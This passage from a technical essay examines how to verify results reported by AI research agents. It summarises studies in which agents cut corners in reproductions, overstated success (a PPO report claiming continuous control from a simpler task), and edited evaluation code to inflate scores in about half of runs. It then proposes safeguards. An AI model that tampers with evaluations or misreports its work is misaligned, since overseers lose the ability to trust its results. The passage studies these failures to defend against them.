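A logged value can also be correct but come from a different experiment than the one the report describes. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, looked for this problem with ABE-Ralph, a system that had an AI agent reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods. Each method had a contract listing the original paper's claims, datasets, baselines, metrics and essential components. ABE-Ralph checked the agent's results file, report and code against the contract, without using a tracker's database.

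It flagged 17 of the 30 reproductions. Sixteen were incomplete, six had changed the training or evaluation procedure, and five had left out or replaced a central part of the method or the comparison. In four, the reduced scale reversed the original conclusion, and in two, the results had unexpected names. Many reproductions had several of these problems.

The next table describes five of the cases. The last column is an inference about what a metric check would have returned if the report had repeated the logged scores.

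| Method | What the original called for | What the agent ran | Metric check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS (summarizing text) | Fine-tuning a pretrained model | Training from scratch for 3 epochs on 50,000 samples | Agreement |
| ViT (classifying images) | Large-scale pretraining | Training from scratch on a small dataset | Agreement |
| ColBERT (searching text) | Training with "hard negatives", wrong passages that look relevant | Training without them | Agreement |
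| PPO (learning by trial and error) | Tasks with continuous movement | Nine runs that all crashed, plus a simpler task | Missing evidence for continuous movement |
| DDIM (generating images) | A speed comparison with an older method, DDPM | 4 of 12 planned conditions, none with DDPM | Missing evidence for the comparison |

A metric check would therefore catch some of the incomplete experiments, because the log would have no value to match the claim. The agent's PPO report claimed success at continuous control based only on the simpler task, and looking up the results for each task would have exposed that. The first three cases are harder to catch because their logged values exist and are accurate.

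The PEGASUS case also shows that a reduced experiment can be unfair to the original research. The agent's version scored 32% below one rival model and 55% below another, which reversed the original paper's ranking. Someone reading only the scores could conclude that the original claim was false.

The counts are rough because a program sorted the problems into categories by searching the verification output for phrases such as "from scratch" and "time budget". The categories also mix shortcuts with ordinary failures. For example, one of the five cases of a missing or replaced method was a model whose training became unstable.

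The contracts may also have allowed some cuts. The sample contract, for a search method called DPR, permits a smaller model and fewer epochs to fit the computing budget. Yu and colleagues' main text lists DPR as a case of misnamed results, but their appendix lists it as problem-free.

The evidence for replaced components is weaker still. The main example is RAG, a method that retrieves documents for a language model to answer from. According to the main text, the language model failed to run and the agent replaced it with a simple text lookup. According to the appendix, retrieval failed and the language model answered from memory. These are different failures, and only the first involves an agent replacing a component.

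Yu and colleagues also removed each of ABE-Ralph's three checks in turn. Removing the numeric check lowered the system's average score of 44.2 by only 0.7 points, while removing the language model's review of the experiment's logic lowered it by 5.5. They conclude that checking numbers is not enough. They are probably right, but this test is weak evidence because the numeric check in the published algorithm tests only whether the results file has entries for the right datasets and method, not whether the values are correct.

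### Which checks would catch a wrong logged value?

The following table applies four checks to hypothetical versions of run A. In each row, the report repeats the logged value.

| Error | Metric check | Recomputation | Rerun of the agent's code | Settings compared with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code logs a fixed 0.943 | No | Yes | No | No |
| The code scores the model on its training data | No | Yes | No | Only if the run logged which data it scored |
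| The model trained on the validation data | No | No | No | Only if the run logged its training data |
| The model trained on a tenth of the data described | No | No | No | Only if the run logged the amount |

Reading the code could reveal all four errors, if the code in the repository is the code that ran. A tracker can help confirm this by recording the code version of each run.

### Recomputation outside the agent's workspace

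*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compared reported scores with trusted ones on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. An evaluation script in the agent's workspace produced the reported score, and separate reference code produced the trusted one. In the protected settings, the reference code ran from a clean copy outside the workspace. The reported score was the script's output, not a number in an agent's write-up, so the comparison tests the logged value itself.

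When agents could edit the evaluation code, about half of their runs ended with a compromised score, and scoring the model with outside code prevented this.

The control runs, in which the agent changed nothing, are more useful for interpreting a mismatch. The two scores still differed in 7 of 120 runs with one language model and 4 of 120 with another. The choice of language model shouldn't matter when the agent makes no changes, so the results can be combined into 11 of 240 runs, or 4.6%. The true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%.

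Atinafu and Cohen therefore call a run compromised only if there is evidence besides the mismatch, such as a changed evaluation script or a record that the training code opened the test data. Under this rule, they classified none of the control runs as compromised.

The rule matters most when tampering is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve tampering and all 10 produce a mismatch. If 4.6% of the other 990 runs also produced a mismatch, that would add about 46, so fewer than one mismatch in five would be due to tampering.

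An inconclusive mismatch still needs an explanation, because at least one of the two scores is wrong or measures something different. Atinafu and Cohen suggest that wrong labels in the test set or small differences between copies of a dataset could cause it. Wrong labels seem an unlikely cause if both scores were computed on the same test data, since they would affect both equally.

The full set of protections, which included recomputing the metric and blocking access to test data during training, added about 2% to the median run time in the control runs, where the agent was inactive. With active agents, protecting the evaluation added roughly 25% to 31%, partly because those agents triggered more evaluations. The added time would be a much smaller share of a long experiment with a single final evaluation. If training takes ten hours and scoring the model takes five minutes, one recomputation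 adds less than 1%.

These results come from three tasks and two small, older language models, so the rate of tampering may not apply to current agents. The finding about harmless mismatches depends less on the language model, because the control agent did nothing, but it may depend heavily on the evaluation code. Other projects should therefore measure their own rate of harmless mismatches before deciding what a mismatch means.

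Recomputing a metric can't detect that a model trained on the test data. Keeping the test labels outside the agent's workspace mostly prevents this. The agent submits its predictions to an outside program, which returns a score. An agent with unlimited submissions can still choose its best result, so the program should limit or record the number of attempts.

### Separate write permissions

A tracker is more trustworthy if the agent can read its records but not write to them. A ledger like Wong's stops the agent from deleting a failed run or changing an old score.

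Recording a value in a ledger does not make it correct. If the agent's code calculates the accuracy and a separate control program copies it into the ledger, the ledger will preserve a made-up 0.943. The program that writes the final score should therefore also calculate it. Training curves are harder to protect because they usually come from the agent's code, so it makes sense to label them as the agent's values and keep them apart from the trusted score.

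### Settings and components

A checker can compare the number of epochs, the amount of data and the starting model in the tracker with those given in the report. This would have exposed the PEGASUS shortcut if the run had logged those settings.

Some changes are harmless, so the checker has to distinguish them from the ones that matter. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a run exceeds the graphics card's memory. Shrinking the images from 256 to 64 pixels on each side changes the experiment, but processing fewer images at a time and combining the results before each update usually doesn't.

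Logged settings also come from the agent's code, so they can be as wrong as the metrics. Comparing them with the length of the metric history helps catch errors, unless the code also logs a fake history.

ABE-Ralph searches the main program for the components that the contract requires. The published algorithm checks only whether each component is present, so it would accept one that the code defines but never uses. The paper also describes a stricter test that compares how the parts of the program call each other.

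### Implausible run times and scores

Simple arithmetic can sometimes rule out a result. Suppose each of run A's five epochs covers 50,000 images and the hardware can process at most 1,000 images per second. Training must then take at least 250 seconds, so a 20-second run can't have completed all five epochs. The checker should take the duration from the computing cluster's records, because in MLflow the calling program supplies the timestamps.

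This test works poorly for quick experiments. A hundred episodes of the grid task in Submission 220 would take at most 8,000 steps, which a computer might simulate in seconds. A plausible run time also doesn't prove much, since code can train a model properly and then log a different number.

A score can also be higher than the task should allow. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of research integrity in AI systems, includes a classification task with noisy labels and an accuracy ceiling of about 70%. An accuracy well above that counts as fabrication unless the report discloses an explanation, such as additional data. Wrong test labels create this kind of ceiling because correct predictions get marked as errors. If 30% of the labels are wrong, for example, even a perfect classifier will score only 70%.

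The comparison needs no rerun, but it works only if someone knows the ceiling, and it misses invented numbers below that ceiling. Outside a test designed for this purpose, a surprisingly high score could be a real advance, so it is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of fabrication.

### Reruns with new code

Rerunning the agent's own code repeats any mistake in that code. A rerun can show that a result wasn't due to luck, but someone has to write new code from the report's description to test whether the experiment measured the right thing.

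If the new version's result falls outside the range that random variation allows, the original code may be wrong, the new code may be wrong, or the report may omit an important detail. Comparing the two programs step by step can usually narrow down the cause, but it takes skilled work as well as computing time.

Rerunning only the results that matter most keeps the extra computing manageable. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours for 150 training jobs, an average of 16 GPU-hours per job. Repeating every job would double that total, but rerunning an average-sized final experiment three times would add 48 GPU-hours, or 2%.
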